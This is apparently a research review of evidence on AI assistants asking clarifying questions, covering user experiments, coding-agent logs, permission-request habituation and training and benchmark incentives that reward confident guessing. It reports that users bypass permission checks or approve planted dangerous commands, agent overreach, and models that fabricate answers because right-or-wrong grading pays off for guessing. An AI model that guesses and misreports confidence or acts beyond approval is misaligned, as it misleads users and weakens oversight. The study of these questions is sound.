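All of these differences were statistically significant. People who answered questions also felt that the assistant understood their requirements and preferences better, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. Ratings of general trust in the assistant did not differ between the groups, although 81% of those who answered questions agreed that the questions made them trust the final response more. Both results can hold because people can trust one recommendation more without changing their opinion of the assistant.

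Some of the higher acceptance reflects better recommendations. Without questions, the system chose at random between the preferences left open. When the assistant asked first, requests for a change based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11%. The shorter review time may also be partly harmless, because people had already thought about some of the options while answering, and the researchers started timing only when the recommendation arrived.

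But the questions did not correct the planted errors, and people who had answered questions were more lenient, accepting more of the faulty recommendations too. Both groups were about equally good at telling correct recommendations from faulty ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty recommendations was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

People who were asked questions were more lenient mainly about errors in the parts of the task the assistant had asked about. For example, if someone said they would rather install the lock themselves, the faulty recommendation respected that choice but named a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, which broke the one-week requirement. People accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of error. When the error was in a part the assistant had not asked about, they accepted 43%, close to the 39% in the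 group that got no questions.

Their written requests for changes show the same pattern. People who answered questions identified the error in 23% of cases when the assistant had asked about that part of the decision and in 37% when it had not. People who got no questions identified it in 38% of cases. Across all the faulty recommendations, though, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

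Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Users may feel that a matter they have already discussed is settled and doesn't need checking again. Or they may read a recommendation less carefully because it reflects their own choice and so seems to suit them well. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because every answer users gave shaped the recommendation.

People accepted 39% of faulty recommendations when the assistant asked no questions and 52% when it did. If these rates held elsewhere, questions would have to prevent a quarter of an assistant's faulty recommendations, reducing every 100 to 75, just to keep people from accepting more than the original 39. Many questions may prevent that many, but this experiment held the number of errors fixed, so it couldn't test whether they do.

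It also complicates the claim that users' dislike discourages companies from asking. These users were more satisfied when the assistant asked, and they accepted more of its work, so a company tracking either measure would have a reason to ask. Both measures would also make the questions look better than they were, because a faulty recommendation that the user accepts counts as a success.

### What decides the reaction

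Relevance has the most consistent support, from Bing's logs to Tix's pilot, but it means more than being on topic. People seem to welcome a question when its answer would make a difference that is harder to make later. A letter may need the name of an organization, for example, but asking for it first gains nothing if the user can add it just as easily afterwards.

There is no fixed limit to how many questions people will accept. About half of the shoppers whose answers the system corrected said they would answer 6 to 10 questions, and people with health concerns were happy to wait through at least four turns. The shoppers' fatigue rose sharply when their answers stopped getting them closer to the product. An assistant that has asked three questions without visible progress should probably be more reluctant to ask a fourth.

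A question's format affects whether people notice it and how long they take to answer. The shoppers needed about 7 seconds for each yes-or-no question, and 98% of the group with corrected answers found the questions easy. Zheng and colleagues offered two options with a benefit and a drawback of each, so participants didn't have to work out the trade-off themselves. The health chatbot's questions failed when they were buried in long answers, although people said they valued those answers.

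Effort alone doesn't seem to put people off. Tix's participants had to type their answers, and some in the pilot wrote several paragraphs, yet they valued the open-ended questions most. People probably feel their effort is wasted when they don't know the answer. Shoppers took an average of 10.8 seconds to choose "not sure", compared with 6.6 seconds to answer correctly, and "not sure" gave the system little information.

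People also want to see that their answer had an effect. The shoppers saw a new set of products after every reply. Tix's participants did not know that one of their two documents ignored their answers, but some noticed, and one complained that it "does not take adequate note of the answers". Seeing this effect may also make people careless. When an assistant picks a lock for self-installation, the user can tell that it used their answer, but not whether the lock will arrive on time.

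Experience with AI may also matter. In Tix's study, regular users of generative AI at first slightly preferred the documents based on their answers, but strongly preferred the others after making revisions. Less experienced users kept preferring the documents based on their answers. Experienced users may be better at getting what they want through corrections. The groups were too small to settle this, but the difference, if real, would matter to a company whose heaviest users are also its most experienced.

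### Paid participants and carefully chosen questions

In most of these experiments, participants had more reason to put up with questions than users of a commercial product would. Zheng and colleagues paid participants £3 and promised a small bonus for careful answers, so anyone who left in irritation would have lost money. The shoppers could stop answering at any time, but they were also being paid, and the researchers had chosen the product for them. Bing's users had no such reason to stay. As *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out, they could skip the question and go straight to the results, so a low click rate partly reflects how easily they could do without the question.

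The questions were also better than many that people would see in practice. Zheng and colleagues generated three candidate questions for each of 18 preferences, had two researchers rate them, and kept only the best. Participants rated those questions nearly 8 out of 10 for usefulness. By contrast, trained annotators who reviewed Bing's questions and answer choices for 2,000 searches rated only 6.4% good, 86.5% fair and 7.1% bad.

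Most questions from a real system of that period were therefore mediocre, and the evidence on such questions conflicts. In their 2023 study, Zou and colleagues found that mediocre questions did harm. In the later experiment on question order, people who saw only mediocre questions gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.63, almost the same as for good ones. Current language models can write better questions than Bing's 2020 templates, but researchers can't vet every question a chatbot asks millions of people on all kinds of subjects.

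People can like a system without planning to use it again. In the shopping study by Zou and colleagues, 84% of the group with corrected answers found the questions helpful, but only 61% said they would use the system in future. In the group whose real answers sometimes misled the system, 66% found the questions helpful and 40% said they would use it again. On several counts, people in the health study preferred the chatbot that asked questions, but they did not clearly choose it for next time. These results reflect what people expected to do, and nobody checked whether they did it.

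The participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment also didn't have to live with the recommendations they accepted. A real customer might decide the questions had been a waste of time if the lock arrived a week late, or be more willing to answer next time if the lock was well chosen. Satisfaction ratings collected minutes after the recommendation can't measure either reaction.

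## What happens when coding agents stop to ask

The behavior of coding agent users is better evidence than the chatbot experiments of how people treat an assistant that asks questions. These users are working on their own projects and, unlike most participants in the experiments, lose no payment by leaving. Two large records of real use differ on how often the agent asks.

### Two records of real use

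Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that, in 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often on complex goals, but their rate rose more slowly. According to the software vendor Cosmic, Anthropic's chart of these rates shows that on the most complex goals Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.

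Asking more questions on harder tasks makes sense if those tasks leave more decisions open. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), some of which Claude might have obtained earlier by asking. Another 17% interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller groups had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Annoyance at questions isn't among the common reasons, but interruptions are a poor measure of it because Claude has already stopped when it asks.

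The second record, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), comes from Stanford and contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that logs their work with coding agents, and had agreed to publish the logs. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the researchers used only those to measure how often the agent asked and how users responded.

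Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns. The rate was about the same whether it wrote nearly all the code or the user wrote all of it. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. After roughly 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken, which was about 15 times as often as it asked for clarification.

Questions could not have prevented all of that pushback. It includes reports of crashes, which are often unrelated to what the user wanted, and cases where users changed their minds. The 46% is also approximate, because a small language model labeled the prompts. On 100 prompts that two researchers had also labeled, its labels matched theirs 79% of the time on whether the user was pushing back. Still, Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to ask for guidance,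 which leaves users to catch the mistakes.

### Why the two records disagree

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 500,000, all Claude Code | Almost 18,000, about 69% Claude Code |
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Users | Claude Code users in general | Open-source developers who published their logs |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
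| Agent asks | 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals | 3.0–3.2% of turns |
| User interrupts | 7.1% of turns on the most complex goals | 3.5–5.2% of turns |

Baumann and colleagues describe the difference in how often the agent asks as surprising, but they don't explain it. Both rates are for Claude Code, so the difference can't come from comparing different agents. The dates are also unlikely to be the cause, because the rate of asking in SWE-chat stayed fairly stable from January to September, and the first weeks of that period overlap with the period Anthropic studied.

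Easier tasks could account for some of the gap. SWE-chat's median turn is less than half as long as Anthropic's, which suggests smaller requests. The kind of work also matters. Agents in SWE-chat asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, but in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. But difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. If Claude had asked in only 3% of turns on Anthropic's simplest goals, the rate on the most complex ones would have been five times as high, and Anthropic is unlikely to have described that as "more than twice".

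The users also differ. The most common type in SWE-chat is the "expert nitpicker", who gives precise instructions and corrects details while keeping the same goal. Precise instructions leave the agent less to ask about. About 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool, whose developers presumably know coding agents well. The difference in users is a plausible explanation, but neither study tested it.

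The most likely explanation is that the two studies counted different things. Claude Code has a tool called AskUserQuestion that shows the user a question and a set of possible answers. SWE-chat's example of a clarification uses this tool, and its dataset contains 8,601 uses across 229,000 prompts, or about 3.8 per 100. That is close to the reported 3%, which suggests that SWE-chat counted uses of the tool. If so, it missed any question that Claude typed as ordinary text at the end of a reply.

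Anthropic's count seems to be much broader. Its description of the chart refers sometimes to "clarification questions" and sometimes to all stops initiated by Claude, and its list of reasons for stopping includes requests for passwords, test results and approval. If the 16.4% covers all of these stops, and the reasons are the same for complex goals as for the whole sample, Claude would be clarifying a vague request in 13% of those stops, or about 2% of turns, and the two records would nearly agree. Including stops to offer a choice between approaches would raise the figure to about 8%.

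The SWE-chat sessions are public, so someone could run Anthropic's classification on them to see how much of the gap comes from definitions. Until then, neither 3% nor 16% is a reliable estimate of how often Claude Code asks what its user wants.

### What changes with experience

New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

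Anthropic favors the interpretation that users change how they supervise Claude as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Another possible interpretation is that users lose patience with permission requests and switch them off.

The increase in interruptions is the main evidence for Anthropic's reading, since users who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more. But the increase is small. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Some increase would also be likely even if users watched no more closely than before, because users who approve each action can stop Claude by refusing a request,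 while those who have turned the requests off have to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more input.

The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic included only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and published the results on February 18, 2026. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 in that time. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have wanted to give it more autonomy from their first week. Because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, part of the change may be users finding the setting they would have chosen anyway.

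Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the supervision reading some support. It analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Permission requests usually concern execution, while clarifying questions often concern planning, so someone could switch off permission requests without wanting fewer clarifying questions.

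Survey evidence is less favorable to the supervision reading. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. If they were supervising in a different way, they might be expected to review the remaining requests more closely or rely more on safeguards. However, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which is one of the forms of supervision Anthropic describes.

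The two readings are compatible. A user can be tired of permission requests and also have found that watching the agent works better.

### Approving out of habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission requests, and the company later gave a figure of 97%. These high rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, since most may deserve approval. Testing whether people read them requires including a request they ought to refuse.

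In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with that check. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, and developers might be more careful with their own files. But this doesn't easily explain the drop during the session, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start. Some may have become bored with the study, though developers would probably also become bored with repeated requests in ordinary work.

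Developers describe the same habit in themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Even so, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 22.4% refused blanket permission because they preferred to be asked each time.

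Repeated approval can also reflect trust, and 57% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A company that sees users approve nearly everything can't tell from the approvals alone whether they trust the agent, are tired of being asked, or have received a long run of harmless requests.

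People may choose to have an agent ask for their approval, then approve actions they should have blocked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants who could set rules in advance mostly chose to have the agent ask them at the time. Those rules blocked less overreach than approving each action individually or having a model review the actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

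Other users deliberately avoid being asked, which is stronger evidence of impatience than a quick click. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. It explains that some users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session.

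The habit may extend to checking finished work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and they put less effort into comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Better agents could explain some of the rise, but Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits the evidence better than trust alone.

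In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

Clarifying questions are less open to this habit because a user can't answer "Which of these two databases should I use?" by reflexively clicking "yes", although a hurried user might pick the first option. In this survey, 57% of developers wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. The share was 66% among those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task, and 40% among the rest. These are stated preferences, and developers might be less welcoming of questions when they are busy. Still, the difference suggests that experience of wrong guesses makes users more willing to be asked.

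### Whether a question drives users away

Neither SWE-chat nor Anthropic's study shows whether a clarifying question made someone leave, answer carelessly or switch to another product. SWE-chat is especially likely to miss users who left, because a session's log never reaches the public repository if the user abandons the agent's work entirely. The sessions that went worst are therefore likely to be missing. Anthropic's study counts questions and interruptions but doesn't track what users did afterwards, and it covers only Anthropic's own models. Switching would be easy for many users, since 91% of respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues used at least two coding agents and 74% used at least three.

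Anthropic's study of expertise measured abandonment but did not examine whether it was related to the agent's questions. It counted a session as abandoned if the user's goal failed and no code was written. Among sessions that ran into trouble, users who appeared to be novices abandoned 19%, while other users abandoned 5% to 7%. Novices would be a good group to study because they may leave more out of their requests and find the resulting questions harder to answer.

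*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a small field study, came closer to measuring whether people keep using an assistant that interrupts them. Its coding assistant interrupted developers 229 times over five days to suggest improvements. Engagement held steady for suggestions made when developers were saving a finished set of changes, but some badly timed ones felt "like advertisement". Eight of the 18 participants chose to keep using the assistant after the study ended. The study had no comparison group whose assistant never interrupted, so it can't show whether the interruptions discouraged the other ten. The suggestions were also closer to follow-up offers than to clarifying questions.

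Logs can also understate how much time a question takes from the user. A user might answer in five seconds but then need much longer to get back to what they were doing. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture and security work. Counting how often the agent asks or the user interrupts would not capture that time.

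Researchers could use existing SWE-chat data to compare what users did after Claude asked with what they did after it guessed on similar requests. The requests would have to be closely matched, because agents ask more often when writing code, and users push back more on that work anyway. A company could run a cleaner test on its own users by randomly varying how readily its agent asks.

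## How training and test scores can reward a confident guess

An assistant acquires many of its habits in training, before customers can react to its questions. If training rewards guessing, the assistant may ask too few questions, even when users would welcome them. The reward could come from the ratings that companies use to train a model, or from the tests they use to compare it with others.

### From a rating to a habit

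Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training on ratings. Raters compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one, and this mark is called a preference label. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labels, then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its replies higher.

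In the usual version, the reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the scores have to fit this formula:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))*

If raters prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question in 80% of comparisons, the reward model scores the direct answer about 1.4 points higher. The assistant then learns to produce more direct answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, trains the assistant on the raters' preferences without a separate reward model, but it also makes direct answers more likely.

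Single-turn rating puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage because raters judge a reply without seeing how the conversation would have continued. A direct answer looks complete, while a question hasn't yet given the user what they asked for. Raters often judge replies to requests that someone else wrote, so they may not notice that an answer has misunderstood what the user wanted.

Ghafouri and colleagues also note that developers often discard or give less weight to items on which raters disagree. Their paper doesn't cover clarifying questions, but raters who interpret an ambiguous request differently will probably disagree about the replies. Discarding such items could therefore remove many of the cases in which a question would have helped.

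### How the ranking can reverse

In an invented example, users ask an assistant to "sort my customers by date". 60% mean the date each customer signed up, and 40% mean the date of each customer's last purchase. The assistant can sort by sign-up date or ask which date the user means. Raters who see only the first reply give 10 points for the right list, 0 for the wrong one and 3 for a question, because asking is sensible but leaves the task unfinished. Raters who see the whole conversation give 10 points for the right list, minus 1 if the user had the trouble of answering a question first.

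| What raters see | Sort by sign-up date | Ask which date |
|---|---:|---:|
| First reply only | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | 3 |
| Conversation after the user has answered | 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The guess scores higher than the question when raters judge only the first reply, but lower when they judge the whole conversation, even though they dislike questions equally in both cases. The fact that an assistant rarely asks questions is therefore not, by itself, evidence that users dislike being asked.

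Guessing can still beat asking when the whole conversation is rated. If 95% of users meant the sign-up date, guessing would score 9.5 and come out ahead. The table also allows a second turn after a question but not after a guess. If users could get a wrong list fixed for a 2-point deduction, guessing would score 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, narrowly beating asking.

The result also depends on how developers combine the ratings. If each user voted for the conversation they preferred, the quick answer would win because the assistant guessed the date correctly for 60% of them. If developers average the scores instead, the clarifying question wins because the average reflects how poorly the other 40% rated the wrong guess.

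### Labels that wait for the user's answer

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) proposed double-turn labels, which judge a clarifying question by the answer the user eventually gets. The paper used short factual questions from Google searches. Many had several acceptable answers because human annotators had interpreted them differently, and each acceptable answer represented one user.

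For each request, the researchers generated six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A language model playing each user replied to the questions, and the assistant then gave its final answers. The researchers scored each question by the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected, and the direct answer by the share it satisfied immediately. Ties went to the direct answer so that the assistant would not learn to ask needlessly.

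The researchers used these labels to train small versions of three open models. For comparison, they trained other versions with a reward model that had learned from 3.8 million single-turn preferences. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that is high when a system gives most of the expected answers and few others.

| F1 on all questions | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
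| Always asks, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn labels raised F1 by 4.4 to 5.6 points over single-turn labels, which the paper summarizes as a gain of 4–5%. But both systems always asked, so the gain came from better questions, not from asking more often. The single-turn reward model only ranked questions against other questions, so the experiment doesn't test whether single-turn labels teach an assistant to answer when it should ask. Zhang and colleagues only "speculate" that current labeling causes the lack of questions.

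Training with double-turn labels made the systems that could choose whether to ask do so more often. The share of cases in which they asked rose from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3, and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. The researchers did not train a single-turn version of these systems, so it is unclear how much of the increase depended on looking ahead.

The paper also reports a 3% gain over existing methods in deciding when to ask. One measure was whether the system answered directly when the request was clear and its answer would be right. On this measure, the Llama 2 version scored 61.9%, compared with 60.1% and 57.7% for two earlier methods and 55.4% for choosing at random. It was much worse at recognizing which requests people had labeled ambiguous, matching those labels 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance (52.1%) and below the 59.0% of one earlier method.

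The simulated users may have made clarifying questions look more useful than they are. Always asking one raised Llama 2's F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 even on requests with only one accepted answer, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help with clear requests too. But the simulated user, unlike most people who ask a factual question, already knew the expected answer. It could hint at that answer, although the researchers discarded replies that contained it.

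The best system reached an F1 of only 36.5, so many answers were still wrong after clarification. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) also identifies answering after the clarification as the bottleneck. This is a problem for double-turn labels, because a good question gets a poor label if the model then answers incorrectly.

### Evidence on whether preference training is to blame

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues measured how preference training affects clarifying questions. They trained the open model Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. At intervals during training, they had the model play the supporter in emotional-support chats and compared its replies with what a human supporter had written at the same point in the chat.

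As preference training went on, the model agreed less with the human supporters about when to clarify (a correlation of −0.78). It clarified in 0.5% of replies before the training and 0.9% afterwards, a difference within the margin of error, while the human supporters clarified in 3.1%. The training seems to have worsened the timing of the model's questions, which were already rare.

Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama models trained on preferences from real people. Clarifying questions, requests to say more and acknowledgments such as "I see" became 7% or 12% less frequent on average, depending on the training method. These averages combine all three behaviors, so they don't show how much the frequency of clarifying questions alone changed.

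The UltraFeedback training data was biased against questions, which appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The count included every kind of question, so follow-up offers may account for some of the difference. Because the labels came from an AI model, the bias is weak evidence about what human raters prefer.

A coding example in *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing how a reward scores a clarifying question. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the code immediately but wrongly assumes that the user wants common words removed. The other asks about the user's preferences first. A language model judging helpfulness scored the immediate code higher. Both replies scored zero on a reward for task success, because the code was wrong and the question had produced no code. The question scored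 much higher on a reward that took the next two or three turns into account.

The example fits the argument about single-turn rating, but it is only one case, chosen to illustrate the method. A proper test would take many ambiguous requests, have reward models score a good clarifying question and a plausible guess for each, and compare the scores.

CollabLLM is a version of Llama 3.1 trained with this kind of look-ahead reward. For each candidate reply, a simulated user continues the conversation. The reward is the average value of the continuations:

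*reward(reply) = E[task success + interactivity − length penalty]*

Task success measures the final result. Interactivity is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation is. The penalty grows with the amount of text. In the document-writing task, models trained to look ahead produced better documents in shorter conversations than models trained on immediate rewards.

The researchers trained a version of Llama on coding tasks, then tested it on answering questions about a passage in conversation. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16.3% for the original Llama, but also on 27.7% of clear ones, up from 9.6%. The interactivity rating may have contributed by rewarding questions for being engaging.

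The researchers also had 201 paid participants write documents with CollabLLM, the original Llama, or the original Llama instructed to ask questions. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original Llama and finished 10.4% sooner. People took longest with the Llama that was instructed to ask questions, and one complained that it asked "the same questions over and over". An assistant that asks more questions can therefore satisfy its users more, but instructing it to ask may not be enough.

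### Other reasons an assistant might not ask

If training teaches models to guess, they might recognize ambiguity without acting on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* found that most models correctly identified 60–80% of ambiguous questions when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, but they almost never asked for clarification when answering. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so they recognized ambiguity less well than the 60–80% suggests. The paper attributes the lack of clarifying questions to the rewards used in training but doesn't test that explanation, and all the models it studied are now old.

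The habit may also begin before preference training. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) points out that even models without instruction training tend to follow instructions, probably because the text they first learned from contains so many examples of it.

In their chat logs, AI assistants asked clarifying questions in 2% of turns, but so did people playing the assistant in a comparison dataset. That rate may therefore not be unusually low, though the tasks differed, so the match doesn't show that 2% is the right rate. Users had to correct misunderstandings in 18% of turns with the AI assistants, compared with 3% with the human ones. Instead of asking, the AI assistants covered several possibilities in 45% of turns by giving more than the user had requested.

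Some models ask clarifying questions when they don't need to. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) found that a model prompted to choose between answering and asking overused clarifying questions on one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model asked in 51.9% of cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of cases that needed one. Rewarding it for every question would not have fixed this timing. Its accuracy was 78.2%, no better than the 79.2% it reached when it never asked.

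### Right-or-wrong grading

Models can learn to guess even when no person rates their answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program rewards the model if its final answer is correct. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether models withhold an answer when a question has no definite one. Training after the initial stage generally made them better at this, except when the question lacked necessary context. The stage that used verifiable rewards made them worse at withholding answers. Users' impatience can't directly explain that result, because a program gave the rewards.

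Developers can change this behavior by changing the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credit for "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. But the reward can also make a model decline too often. When *Abstain-R1* (2026) removed the penalty for declining answerable questions, its model declined far more of them and its accuracy fell sharply.

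Test scores create a similar incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make things up partly because most benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" or a request for clarification earns none. A model therefore scores best on average by guessing, however unsure it is.

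Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix bugs in real software and is scored only on whether the fix passes the tests. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with made-up facts.

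They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* with each question and deducting *t/(1 − t)* points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)*

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A model that is 60% sure should answer at a threshold of 50%, where its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It should hold back at 90%, where the score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.

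The argument shows that the scores reward guessing, but not how much they have influenced any particular model. It also applies only loosely to clarifying questions. Kalai and colleagues exclude ambiguous requests from their definition of an error, because the right answer depends on what the user meant. A clarifying question also differs from "I don't know" because it can lead to a correct answer instead of ending the exchange. Their proposal would make it safer for a model to decline to answer, but the model would still gain nothing by asking a question unless someone replied.

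### Benchmarks that give credit for asking

Several newer benchmarks do reward questions, and some have a simulated user who replies. They differ in how they score a question.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS from about 1,740 real requests to chatbots. It gives credit for asking when a separate model predicts that the user will otherwise run into trouble, and for not asking when that model predicts no trouble. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23%, below the 33% expected by chance. They scored 96% on requests that needed no question and about 2% on the rest. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% when the researchers used the predictions to tell it when to ask. RIFTS doesn't provide answers to the models' questions, so its scores don't measure whether asking would have helped.

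*ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) grades replies by how closely they match an ideal reply. Where the ideal reply is a question, a direct answer gets zero, even if it happens to be what the user wanted. This reverses the incentive created by right-or-wrong grading and could teach a model to ask when a guess would be better.

AskBench, the benchmark in *When and What to Ask* (2026), removes information from a request and has a simulated user supply it if the model asks. A judge grades the final answer and records which of the missing points the model asked about. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) deducts points for wrong assumptions and for repeated or irrelevant questions. It penalizes irrelevant questions less at the start of the conversation, because a heavy penalty there would push models back toward guessing.

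*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores the whole conversation, including how efficiently the model reached the right interpretation. GPT-4.1, an older model without step-by-step reasoning, scored higher on this measure than every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test of only whether the model eventually understood the user would not have measured this efficiency.

| Benchmark | Does anyone answer the question? | How it scores asking |
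|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | No | No credit |
| RIFTS | No | Credit if the user is likely to run into trouble otherwise |
| ClarifyMT-Bench | Varies; the grader sees one reply | Credit if it matches the ideal reply |
| AskBench | Yes | Credit for finding missing information and for the final answer |
| *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* | Yes | Penalties for repeated or irrelevant questions |
| *One More Turn, Less Regret* | Yes | Each question has to justify its cost |

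Most of these benchmarks test conversation, but agent benchmarks can allow questions too. LHAW, described earlier, lets agents question a simulated user during long tasks. But Kalai and colleagues doubt that specialized tests will change much while mainstream ones still reward guessing. They would rather change the scoring of established benchmarks, including SWE-bench.

For clarifying questions, that would also mean adding a user who can reply. Suppose a coding task has two plausible readings and the model has a 60% chance of picking the right one. Guessing would earn 0.6 points on average. If the scoring deducted 0.1 points for a question and the answer led to a correct fix, asking would earn 0.9. A model that stops to ask gets zero under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe.

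## What a company gains and loses when its assistant asks

Once an assistant is in use, its maker can watch what users do as well as how it scores with raters and on tests. The company can measure how many people come back, how long they stay and how much computing each job takes. Asking a question improves some of these numbers and worsens others.

### Which way each measure pushes

The directions in this table are inferences from what each measure counts, not experimental results.

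| Measure | Clarifying question | Follow-up offer |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Worse if users rate the question, better if they rate the improved result | Worse if it annoys users |
| Retention | Either way | Either way |
| Task completion | Worse if a pause counts as failure, better if the company checks the final result | No effect |
| Turns to resolution | Usually worse | Worse if every message counts |
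| Customer-service cases closed without staff | Better if the answer lets the bot finish | Little effect |
| Length of unattended work | Worse, unless the question comes before the work starts | No effect |
| Revenue per token, flat subscription | Better if it saves a second attempt | Worse |
| Revenue per token, usage pricing | No effect, though total revenue may fall | No effect, though total revenue may rise |
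| Messages or minutes per user | Either way | Better |

Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single reply, so these ratings have the same weakness as the preference labels that raters give in training. A user may give a clarifying question a thumbs-down, then give a thumbs-up to the later reply that the question made possible.

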